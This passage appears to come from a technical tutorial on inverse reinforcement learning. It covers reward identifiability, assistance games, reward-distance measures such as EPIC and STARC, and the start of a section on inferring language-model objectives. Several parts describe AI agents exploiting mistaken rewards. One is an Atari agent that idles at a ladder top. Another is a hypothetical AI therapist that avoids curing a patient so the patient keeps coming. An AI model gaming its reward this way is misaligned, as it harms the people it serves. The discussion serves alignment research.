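A softmax policy observed in a single environment determines the reward except for one free number per state, called the potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that the policies of two maximum causal entropy agents with the same reward can together determine that reward up to a constant, if the agents have different discount factors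 or face sufficiently different transition probabilities.

Take the cat that goes to the windowsill 71% of the time, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Suppose its reward may now depend on what it does as well as where it is. Let $a$ be the extra reward for being on the windowsill rather than the rug, and $b$ the extra reward for choosing the windowsill, whatever comes of it. The cat gets $b$ at once and $a$ one step later, so the log-odds of choosing the windowsill are $b+\gamma a$. The observed 71% means that

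$$b+0.9a=0.9$$

which is a line of possible rewards. Now suppose someone carries the cat out of the room after four choices in nine, whichever place it chose. A reward one step away is then worth only $0.9\times5/9=0.5$ of its full value. The candidates on the line make different predictions for this second environment:

| Being on the windowsill ($a$) | Choosing the windowsill ($b$) | Chooses it when left alone | Chooses it when often removed |
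|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 71% | 62% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | −0.9 | 71% | 52% |

If the cat now chooses the windowsill 62% of the time, its reward must also lie on the line $b+0.5a=0.5$. The two lines cross only at $a=1$ and $b=0$, so the cat likes the windowsill and doesn't care about the jump.

The second environment has to differ from the first in the right way. Cao and colleagues require that no potential, apart from a constant, changes the reward in the first environment exactly as some potential changes it in the second. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. With $n$ states, $m$ actions and a transition table $P_a$ for each action, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

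$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

The superscripts 1 and 2 mark the environments. The rank is the number of independent columns. The matrix has one column for each unknown potential, and the required rank is one less than the number of columns because no behaviour can reveal the constant. For the cat, the matrix has four columns and a rank of 3, so it meets the condition. Watching the cat twice in the same environment gives a rank of 2, which is too low.

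Many pairs of environments pass the test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs with 18 states and five actions, and all of them passed. They also passed a pair made from two versions of a 100-cell grid, where the agent's moves went astray 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. Suppose the observer records 1,000 of the cat's choices in each environment. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the standard error of $a$ is about 0.24. With 0.9 and 0.89, it is about 10, because the two lines are nearly parallel and a tiny error in either one moves their crossing a long way. Cao and colleagues therefore advise checking how sensitive the equations are to error, as well as whether they have a unique solution.

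### What more environments cannot settle

Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens whenever part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does or where it is. For example, a driver who hates rainy days and one who loves them may choose the same routes, because no route changes whether it rains.

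Even when the reward is ambiguous, the observer may be able to predict behaviour in a new environment. In Rolland and colleagues' windy grid, the reward stayed ambiguous because the agent could not control the wind that pushed it about. After the observer had seen four experts, each under a different wind pattern, further experts gave no more information about the reward. But any reward that fitted those four also produced the best policy under other wind patterns.

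Knowing the form of the reward can remove the remaining ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that invests under random shocks to its productivity. Observing the firm in two environments left the reward ambiguous, but was enough to determine it exactly once the observer knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment.

The main drawback of this approach is that the observer needs control over the environment, although Rolland and colleagues point out that an environment may change by itself while the agent adapts. The observer must also assume that the reward stays the same. If being carried out of the room frightens the cat and makes it want a hiding place, the two lines describe different rewards, so the point where they cross doesn't give either one.

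### A deadline as a second environment

Sometimes one environment is enough. If the cat knows its next choice is its last, it won't collect the reward for being on the windowsill, so the log-odds of that choice are just $b$. Comparing its last choice with earlier ones therefore separates $a$ from $b$, much as changing the discount factor did.

*Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for agents with a deadline of this kind. The earlier formula linking a policy's log probabilities to rewards and values holds separately at each time step, with all values zero at the deadline. The reward is the same at every step, but the values vary. The test finds the set $K$ of all changes to the reward that changes in the values could cancel at every step at once. If $K$ contains only constants, the policy determines the reward up to a constant. The computing time grows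 only polynomially with the size of the problem.

On a five-by-five grid with 15 steps, the reward passed the test when the agent had a small chance of staying put and failed when it had none. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, an agent that always moves alternates between black and white squares, so a bonus on one colour can cancel a penalty on the other, as with the cat that changed floors at every step. The reward also failed when a barrier stopped the agent from returning to some cells.

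The test can also use prior knowledge about the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the only possible changes are those that belong to $K$ and are also weighted sums of those features. Shehab and colleagues put a burger restaurant and a charging station on a grid with a barrier, and assumed that the reward depended only on the distance to each. In three of four layouts, this ruled out every change, so the policy determined the reward exactly. In the other layout, the policy determined the reward up to an added constant.

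### Choosing environments one after another

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer use each result to choose the next environment. Their demonstrator always acts optimally, so the observer keeps only the rewards that satisfy Ng and Russell's condition in every environment. No experiment can rule out constant rewards or determine the reward's scale, so Amin and Singh set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1.

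If the observer can choose any transitions at all, the method is a pair of binary searches:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose in each pair which state to stay in for ever. Repeat with the winners until one state remains, which is the best. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and the worst state otherwise. Raise the probability if the agent stays and lower it if the agent gambles.

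If the agent prefers the kitchen to a 50% chance of the best state but not to a 75% chance, the kitchen's reward is between 0.5 and 0.75. One environment can contain a choice for every state, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01, the method needs 21 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven for the gambles.

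Because nobody can rearrange a real environment this freely, Amin and Singh also studied an observer who can only put up walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Their greedy method picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining candidate reward functions, whatever the agent does. To save computation, they compared only ten random mazes each time, using a sample of the remaining candidates.

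With any single maze, the error was more than 5 in at least one cell. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with the greedy method and 0.97 with the better of two ways of picking mazes at random. The greedy method reached 0.97 after 16 mazes, so it needed about a third fewer mazes to get the same result. These figures are for an observer who sees what the agent would do in every cell, which a few walks through the maze wouldn't show.

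### Which question to ask

An observer who can't move walls may still be able to ask questions. Amin and Singh mention earlier methods that ask what the agent would do in a chosen state, or whether a particular reward is above some number. To compare possible questions, the observer can calculate each one's expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the reward. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$, and data $D$ so far,

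$$\text{gain}(q)=H\big(P(y\mid q,D)\big)-\sum_r P(r\mid D)\,H\big(P(y\mid q,r)\big)$$

$H$ is again entropy, here in bits. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the observer knew the reward. The difference is how much the observer can expect to learn about the reward from the answer.

Suppose a driver values saving ten minutes at £1, £3, £5 or £7, all equally likely, and answers by softmax choice with $\beta=1$ per pound. The observer can ask whether the driver would pay a certain toll to save ten minutes:

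| Toll | Chance of a yes | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | 74% | 0.33 |
| £4 | 50% | 0.44 |
| £8 | 8% | 0.11 |

The £4 question is best because it splits the candidates in half. Asking the driver to choose between two identical roads would give an equally unpredictable answer, but the gain would be zero because the driver would pick at random whichever candidate was true.

The advantage of choosing questions carefully grows with the number of candidates. With 1,000 possible values and a driver who never makes mistakes, halving the candidates each time takes ten questions, while asking about the boundaries between them in random order takes about 670 on average. If the answers are noisy, the observer needs more questions, and the estimate of how informative each answer is depends on the assumed choice rule. Questions also take up the driver's time, so one with a small gain may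 not be worth asking, especially if every remaining reward would lead to the same decision.

### Exploring when the transitions are unknown

An observer may also need to learn how the environment works. In online inverse reinforcement learning, the observer samples the environment's transitions to improve its estimate of the reward (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*).

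Errors in some transition probabilities affect the inferred reward more than others. At the junction, the observer used the back road's known reward and subtracted the expected contribution of jams to calculate the motorway's reward. The jam had a soft value of −4.31, so an error of 0.1 in the probability of a jam changes the inferred reward by $0.9\times0.1\times4.31\approx0.39$. An observer who already knows that the back road always leads to work should make all its test drives on the motorway. A hundred drives there give the probability of a jam to within about 0.04 and the motorway's reward to within about 0.16. If the observer split the hundred drives evenly between the two roads, the error in the motorway's reward would be 0.22.

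*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) presents an algorithm that chooses what to observe. It tracks which rewards are still plausible and explores the parts of the environment that should narrow them down most. It must reach those parts step by step, whereas earlier methods assumed that the observer could sample any state on request. This is more realistic, but exploring takes time and can be dangerous in environments where mistakes do serious harm.

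### A demonstrator who wants to be understood

So far the demonstrator has had no interest in what the observer learns. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function. Only the person knows what it is. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call this an assistance game. Over $T$ steps, both players try to maximise the same expected total:

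$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_\theta(s_t,x_t,y_t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the person's action at step $t$, $y_t$ is the assistant's, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The assistant sees the person's actions but not $\theta$. It only has to help, not recover the reward, so it may act before it is certain or wait to see more. The person may do better by choosing actions that teach the assistant about $\theta$ than by taking the action that is best at that moment.

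Suppose someone gets a reward of 1 from a cup of tea and either 0 or 0.9 from a cup of coffee. The assistant thinks the two possible rewards for coffee are equally likely. Today there is one cup of each on the table. The assistant will then buy either tea or coffee for the next ten cups, and tea costs 0.6 more per cup, which counts against the shared reward.

A person who thinks only of today takes the tea in either case, so the assistant learns nothing and buys coffee, because coffee is worth 0.45 per cup on average and tea only 0.4 after its cost. This is a bad result for someone who dislikes coffee.

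A person who is teaching takes the coffee if they like it, at a loss of 0.1. If both players understand this, taking the tea now shows that the person dislikes coffee, so the assistant buys tea. The coffee drinker is 0.1 worse off than before and the tea drinker is 4 better off, so the pair gains 1.95 on average.

The assistant can do harm by wrongly assuming that the person is teaching. If someone who likes both drinks takes the one they like best today, the assistant becomes certain that they dislike coffee and buys ten cups of tea. They get 0.4 per cup instead of 0.9, and lose 5 in total. An assistant that assumed ordinary optimal choice would have bought the coffee. Treating actions as lessons lets the assistant infer more from each one, but it also leads the assistant to infer things the person didn't mean to convey.

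### Building houses with an assistant

Earlier studies of assistance games mostly used small grids with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals in Minecraft, a game about placing and breaking blocks. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Each correct change to the blocks earns a reward of 1 and each incorrect change earns a reward of −1, whoever makes it.

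PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly here because it had to learn to guess the house and to act on the guess at the same time. Its early guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the person will do next. The program uses both predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions before it chooses one.

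Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistants with simulated people. They compared AssistanceZero with PPO, then used a more realistic simulated person to compare it with two assistants that learn by imitation. The pretrained assistant learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion program predicts code. The fine-tuned assistant began with the same training, then learned to copy an expert human helper.

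| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| *First simulated person* | | |
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |
| *More realistic simulated person* | | |
| None | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen real people then built houses alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke other misplaced blocks itself.

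Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual last stage in training chatbots, because they couldn't easily apply it to this game. Their results show that an assistance game can beat imitation here, but not how it compares with the method it is meant to replace.

An assistance game needs a model of the person, and a poor model produces a poor assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models. Two maximised reward, one of them in a way that approximates softmax choice, and both finished at least 99% of the house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. Assistants trained with these two models did worst. A model that only imitated recorded players was too slow, finishing 41%. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation and planning, and the combined model that Laidlaw and colleagues chose finished 75%. It needed only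 18 recorded sessions from five people, but they were all building houses from a visible plan, so their goals were unusually clear.

### Helping someone who is still learning what they like

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people know their own reward function, but someone who has never eaten durian doesn't know whether they like it. In the assistive multi-armed bandit (Chan et al., 2019), the person learns what they like only by trying it. In each round, the person suggests an arm, the assistant decides which arm to play, and only the person sees the reward. Unlike a passive observer, the assistant can change what the person experiences.

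The assistant has to track what the person believes as well as what is true, so the problem is much harder to solve exactly. Chan and colleagues instead trained a neural network with memory to assist several kinds of simulated learner.

The person who learns best alone isn't always the easiest to help. For example, suppose two gamblers each face two machines that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The first tries each machine five times and then sticks with the one that paid more often. This gambler ends up on the worse machine about 5% of the time, and so averages 0.73 per play afterwards. The second chooses the same machine again after a win and the other one after a loss, and averages only 0.63 when playing alone.

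The order reverses when the gamblers have an assistant who knows their habits. The assistant can tell from each of the second gambler's suggestions whether the last play won, so it learns as much as if it saw the payouts. It can soon play the better machine nearly every time, for an average close to 0.75. From the first gambler, it learns only which machine did better over ten plays, and it can't tell when that result was due to bad luck.

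This depends on knowing how the person learns. If the assistant applies the second gambler's code to someone who repeats a choice out of curiosity, it will count losses as wins and may steer them towards the worse machine.

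## Checking and using a recovered reward

An observer can test an inferred reward by inferring it from part of the log and using it to predict the remaining actions, but a wrong reward can pass this test. For example, the log probabilities of a driver's choices, treated as rewards, predict those choices exactly as well as the true reward does, yet they badly understate the penalty for a jam. The held-out trips also come from the same driver on the same roads, so they don't test what the reward implies elsewhere.

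Another common test is to train a new agent on the reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward can fail this test, because the training may go wrong, and that a bad reward can pass it. Suppose someone likes place A best, then B, then C, and the observer infers the order A, C, B. The trained agent correctly goes to A, but if A later closes, it goes to C instead of B.

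### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In a benchmark, researchers know the true reward and can compare the inferred one with it directly. Subtracting one from the other is a poor way to compare them, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Inferred rewards of 20, 10 and 0 rank all policies identically, but the straight-line distance between the two lists is about 20. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 are only about 0.045 away from −0.02, −0.01 and 0, which rank all policies in the opposite order. Potential shaping also changes the numbers without changing the ranking.

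Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that ignores both scale and shaping, called equivalent-policy invariant comparison, or EPIC. It first adjusts each reward to cancel any shaping:

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving state $s$ by 10, it also lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by 10, and the formula subtracts that average. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

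$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that an agent that is optimal for one reward loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert r\rVert}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

under the other reward $r$, where $\lVert r\rVert$ is the typical size of $r$. $K$ is large if the optimal policies for the two rewards often make transitions that are rare in the chosen collection. With $\gamma=0.9$, a typical reward of 1, $K=10$ and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 16. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to only 10, so the guarantee is loose.

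In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe and colleagues object that EPIC's adjustment evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. Drawing the two states independently produces many transitions that can't happen, such as jumps across a map. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, add that EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies alike. Their own family of distances, standardised reward comparison or STARC, uses the environment's transition probabilities and has three steps:

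1. Remove shaping and redistribution. Pick any fixed policy $\pi$, compute its values under the reward, and replace the reward with

$$c(r)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]-V^{\pi}(s)$$

2. Rescale. Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure. Take half the straight-line distance between the two rescaled rewards.

The earlier trip from A to B to the end illustrates the first step. The original rewards were 0 for reaching B, 1 for leaving it and 0 for waiting there, and shaping changed them to 9, −9 and −1. If $\pi$ always moves on at once, B has a value of 1 under the original rewards and −9 under the reshaped ones. With either set of rewards, the formula gives 0 for reaching B, 0 for leaving it and −0.1 for waiting.

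With only one state, the first step amounts to subtracting the average if $\pi$ picks actions at random. The table compares several rewards for three actions with the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0:

| Rewards | After removing shaping | After rescaling | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 10, 0, −10 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71, 0 | 0.5 |
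| 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

The zero reward, which fits any behaviour, no longer passes for a correct answer.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance limits the possible loss from above and below. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total true reward that a policy can expect and $\hat J(\pi)$ its total under the inferred reward. Then there are positive constants $L$ and $U$, which don't depend on the two rewards, such that

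$$L\,d(r,\hat r)\;\leq\;\max_{\hat J(\pi_2)\geq\hat J(\pi_1)}\frac{J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)}{\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)}\;\leq\;U\,d(r,\hat r)$$

The middle term is the most true return an agent can lose by switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the inferred reward, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. This worst-case loss is therefore guaranteed to be small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large. Any other distance with both properties is equal to STARC up to constant factors.

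The third row of the table shows why the bound covers all pairs of policies, not just the best ones. Rewards of 2, 0 and 1 identify the best action correctly, so an agent that fully maximises them loses nothing. But if the agent goes from choosing between the first two actions with equal probability to always taking the third, its inferred reward stays at 1 while its true reward falls from 1.5 to 0, three quarters of the full range. Training that stops early could leave the agent taking the third action.

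In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measured length the same way. In larger environments, researchers have to estimate STARC from samples, and noise inflates the result. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a reshaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order.

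Computing any of these distances requires the true reward, which nobody has outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest inferring the reward by several methods and trusting the largest group of similar answers. This would catch errors peculiar to one method, but not a false assumption that the methods share, such as that people never take detours to avoid temptation.

### When the environment changes

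A softmax demonstrator's policy determines the ranking of all policies in the environment where the observer watched it. Skalse and Abate proved that this guarantee fails if the transition probabilities change by any amount, even in one state. For any observed behaviour, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. The same happens if the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect transitions in at least one state. Both results hold for all three standard choice rules.

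It may seem odd that a tiny change can do so much damage. The reason is that redistribution can hide enormous rewards that cancel exactly. At the junction, the motorway has a reward of −1 and leads to a jam 20% of the time. The driver would behave identically with a reward of 199 for finding the road clear and −801 for meeting a jam, because

$$0.8\times199+0.2\times(-801)=-1$$

If the risk of a jam rises to 21%, the motorway's average under these rewards drops to −11, so the back road, at −3, looks much better. Under the true reward, the motorway is still the right choice.

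Skalse and Abate illustrate a complete reversal with a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands straight ahead or on either diagonal with equal probability. One reward function assigns 1 to each landing. Another assigns −1 to landing straight ahead and 2 to each diagonal. Both average 1, so if steps to the left have the opposite rewards, the agent behaves the same way under both functions. If the grid is no longer slippery and every step lands straight ahead, the agent goes right under the first function and left under the second.

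Changing the discount factor causes similar problems through potential shaping. In the earlier loan example, raising it from 0.89 to 0.9 reversed the adviser's recommendation.

These examples need large rewards that nearly cancel, and an observer can often rule those out. If the rewards for a clear road and a jam differ by at most 10, raising the risk of a jam by one percentage point changes the average reward by at most 0.1. A reward that depends only on the current state can't be redistributed across outcomes. This may be why Levine and colleagues' Gaussian process reward, which depended on features of the state, worked on new stretches of motorway.

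Gleave and colleagues tested transfer directly in a maze where an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. They trained new agents on each reward, first in the original maze and then with the wall moved. A policy from the original maze would have run straight into the moved wall. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance from the truth | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
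|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Examples labelled with their reward | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations (AIRL, reward on states only) | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |

The two rewards that transferred well don't contradict the theorems, because they came from labels and comparisons, which carry information that behaviour lacks. The AIRL reward also failed in the original maze, so moving the wall was not the main reason it failed.

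### What optimisation does to errors

The policy that AIRL trained alongside the reward earned −5.4 in the original maze, about as much as an agent trained on the true reward. A new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward earned −27.3. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable where the first policy went, but not on the transitions that a new learner tries.

Training pushes a policy towards the behaviour with the highest recovered reward, and the highest values tend to include the largest overestimates. These overestimates are often for things the demonstrator never did, because there was no data to correct them.

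Suppose that 99.9% of the time a demonstrator takes one good action, which has a reward of 1, and divides the other 0.1% among 100 poor actions with a reward of 0. The assessor estimates the good action's reward exactly, and its errors on the poor actions are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average squared error over the demonstrator's choices is only 0.001. But the highest estimate among the 100 poor actions will be about 2.5, so an agent that maximises the estimated reward will pick that action and receive a reward of 0. With 10,000 poor actions, the highest estimate would be about 3.9.

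Low training error does not generally guarantee low regret, as noted in the subtitle of a paper by Fluri and colleagues. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a blog post about the mathematics of such failures, lists the paper.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately built a "mirage" reward in their maze that equals the true reward except near one spot, far from the agent on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Experts almost never go there because the spot is not close to the best path to the goal. Measured on an expert's trajectories, the mirage reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. But agents trained on the mirage reward earned about −30. When they used a mixture of the expert policy and a random one to measure the distance, it rose to 0.40, because the expert policy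 often took the agent round the wall and the random one then made it stray from the goal.

So a check has to cover the places a trained agent might go, not just where the demonstrator went, and that is hard to arrange in advance. The reward that led a robot to move a spoon behind a person's head had passed its test on new trajectories because almost none of them went behind the head.

### Means recorded as ends

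Some errors in a recovered reward are systematic. For example, people often choose something unpleasant because of what it leads to, and an observer may mistakenly conclude that they like it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how bad the results of this error can be.

Their example could describe a cat that lives in a house, where each moment is worth 0. Dinner is worth 20, but the way there leads through a cold hallway, which is worth −1. The hallway door opens on only one attempt in a hundred. From the hallway the cat can go on to dinner, after which it is back in the house. Always heading for dinner earns an average of

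$$\frac{0.01\times(20-1)}{1+2\times0.01}\approx0.19$$

per step. An observer sees the cat rush into the hallway whenever the door opens, and infers that the hallway is worth 0.5. Everything else in the inferred reward is correct. Under this reward, staying in the hallway for ever earns 0.5 per step and going to dinner earns only 0.20. A device that opened and shut doors to maximise it would trap the cat in the hallway, at a true reward of −1 per step. No other policy is worse.

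Marklund and colleagues define the confusion as a blend of the true reward with the value of each state:

$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\kappa)\,r+\kappa V^{*}$$

$V^*$ is the future reward above the long-run average, $c>0$ and $k$ set the scale and zero point, and $\kappa$ is the share of value in the blend. For the cat, a share of just over 6% is enough to make the hallway look best. They prove that in this three-state problem any fixed share, however small, leads to the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and hard enough to reach.

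A common way of learning from comparisons produces exactly this mistake. It assumes that people compare two clips by the reward inside each one. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also count the value of the state where a clip ends, so the probability of choosing clip 1 over clip 2 is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{t}r(s_t)+V^{*}(s_T)-\sum_{t}r(s'_t)-V^{*}(s'_{T'})\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

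If each clip is a single step and both start from the same state, the rewards inside the clips cancel and only the values of their end states differ. With enough comparisons to link all the states, the function learned as the reward is $V^*$ plus a constant. Longer clips give a mixture of the reward and $V^*$. An observer who assumed that a demonstrator ignored the future would make a similar mistake.

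Mistaking an action's advantage for its reward would do less harm. The advantage is how far an action's value falls below that of the best action. It is the true reward with potential shaping applied, so the best policies stay the same. However, Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues (2024) in which agents did poorly when the learned advantage was only approximate.

In a 2018 study of Atari games, an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. This fits the two conditions that Marklund and colleagues identify, since the real goal was hard to repeat, because the game ended when the agent reached it, and the step before it was easy to repeat. They imagine a similar failure in an AI therapist for compulsive hand-washing. If its reward came from comparing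 transcripts of good therapy, it might keep asking the patient to hold off for a minute and never build up to a cure, because a cured patient would stop coming. Their proofs that confusing a step with the goal leads to the worst policy cover only the three-state problem, and they expect their definition of this confusion to be too strict for real cases.

### Acting on a reward that may be wrong

Even if an observer could show that a reward was within some distance of the truth, it isn't clear how an agent should use that fact. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists this as one of its research questions.

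A simple precaution is to keep the agent close to the demonstrated behaviour. The designer subtracts a penalty for departing from the demonstrator's policy $\pi_D$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_D)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\pi(a)\propto\pi_D(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\lambda}$$

In the example with 100 poor actions, each has a probability of 0.001% under $\pi_D$. With $\lambda=1$, the agent takes any of them less than 0.1% of the time. With $\lambda=0.1$, it takes the one with an estimate of 2.5 about 97% of the time, so a weak penalty gives little protection. But the stronger penalty would also stop the agent from using that action if it really were worth 2.5, and an agent that has to stay close to the demonstrator's behavior can't do much better than the demonstrator.

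Another approach is to plan with the whole posterior over rewards. Maximising the posterior mean gives the best result on average, but it can involve risks that a designer might not accept. Suppose a robot has never encountered lava and considers rewards of 10 and −10 for crossing it equally likely. The mean is zero, so if crossing saves time worth 2, the robot crosses. A robot that judges each route by its worst plausible reward goes round, because crossing scores −8 (−10 + 2) and going round scores 0.

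This only helps if the robot is uncertain about the right things. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, considered a designer who writes a reward for a robot after thinking only about grass and dirt. The reward says nothing useful about lava, and a robot that takes it literally drives straight through. They proposed to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The key assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. If $\tilde w$ are the weights the designer wrote and $w$ the true ones, then

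$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ contains the feature totals that a robot following $\tilde w$ collects in the designer's environment, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. If the environment contains no lava, the lava total is zero whatever the designer writes. The weight on lava then has no effect on the fraction and keeps its prior distribution, even if the designer wrote a number for it.

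Computing $\tilde Z$ means solving a planning problem for every possible written reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a shortcut. They have the robot plan with the written reward in the designer's environment, treat the resulting behavior as if it were $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and run maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on it. An observer could likewise treat an inferred reward as a summary of what works in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

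In their grid world, the robot that combined this inference with cautious planning avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed began to conflict, so some cells registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took its reward literally went to those cells, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava but still avoided it by working from raw observations.

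However, a robot that plans cautiously treats anything unfamiliar as a threat, so it would go around even a new surface that was safe and faster to cross. The robot also needs correct information about which environments the designer considered. If it wrongly assumes that some of them contained lava, it will take the lack of a penalty for lava to mean that lava is acceptable.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on this model and requires only that the true reward allow approximate Bayesian inference, so the true reward can be more complicated than anything the designer could write down. In the model, the designer selects a reward from a set of options, so an observer could learn more by choosing the options carefully, much as it would choose which toll to ask a driver about. But the designer judges the options by the behaviour they produce in the training environment, so if that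 environment contains no lava, the designer's choices won't show what they think of lava.

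## Recovering the objectives of language models

Chatbot developers usually train a language model on a reward, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the previous section, the same kind of penalty kept an agent close to a demonstrator. An observer who can sample the model both before and after this training can infer the reward from the change in behaviour.

Here the demonstrator is the language model, which writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, the action is the next token, and the transition just adds that token to the text. Most studies simplify this to a single step, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. In the token-by-token version, the model's behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential, which assigns an arbitrary number to each state.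 *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains this for softmax agents in general. In the single-step version, only one number per prompt is left undetermined.

Language models are a useful test because researchers sometimes know the true reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, an assessor scores the model's responses and training pushes the scores up. Researchers who run this training can compare the reward they recover with the one they used, which nobody can do for a driver or a doctor. Samples are also easy to collect, and the observer chooses the prompts.

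### The reward implied by a change in probabilities

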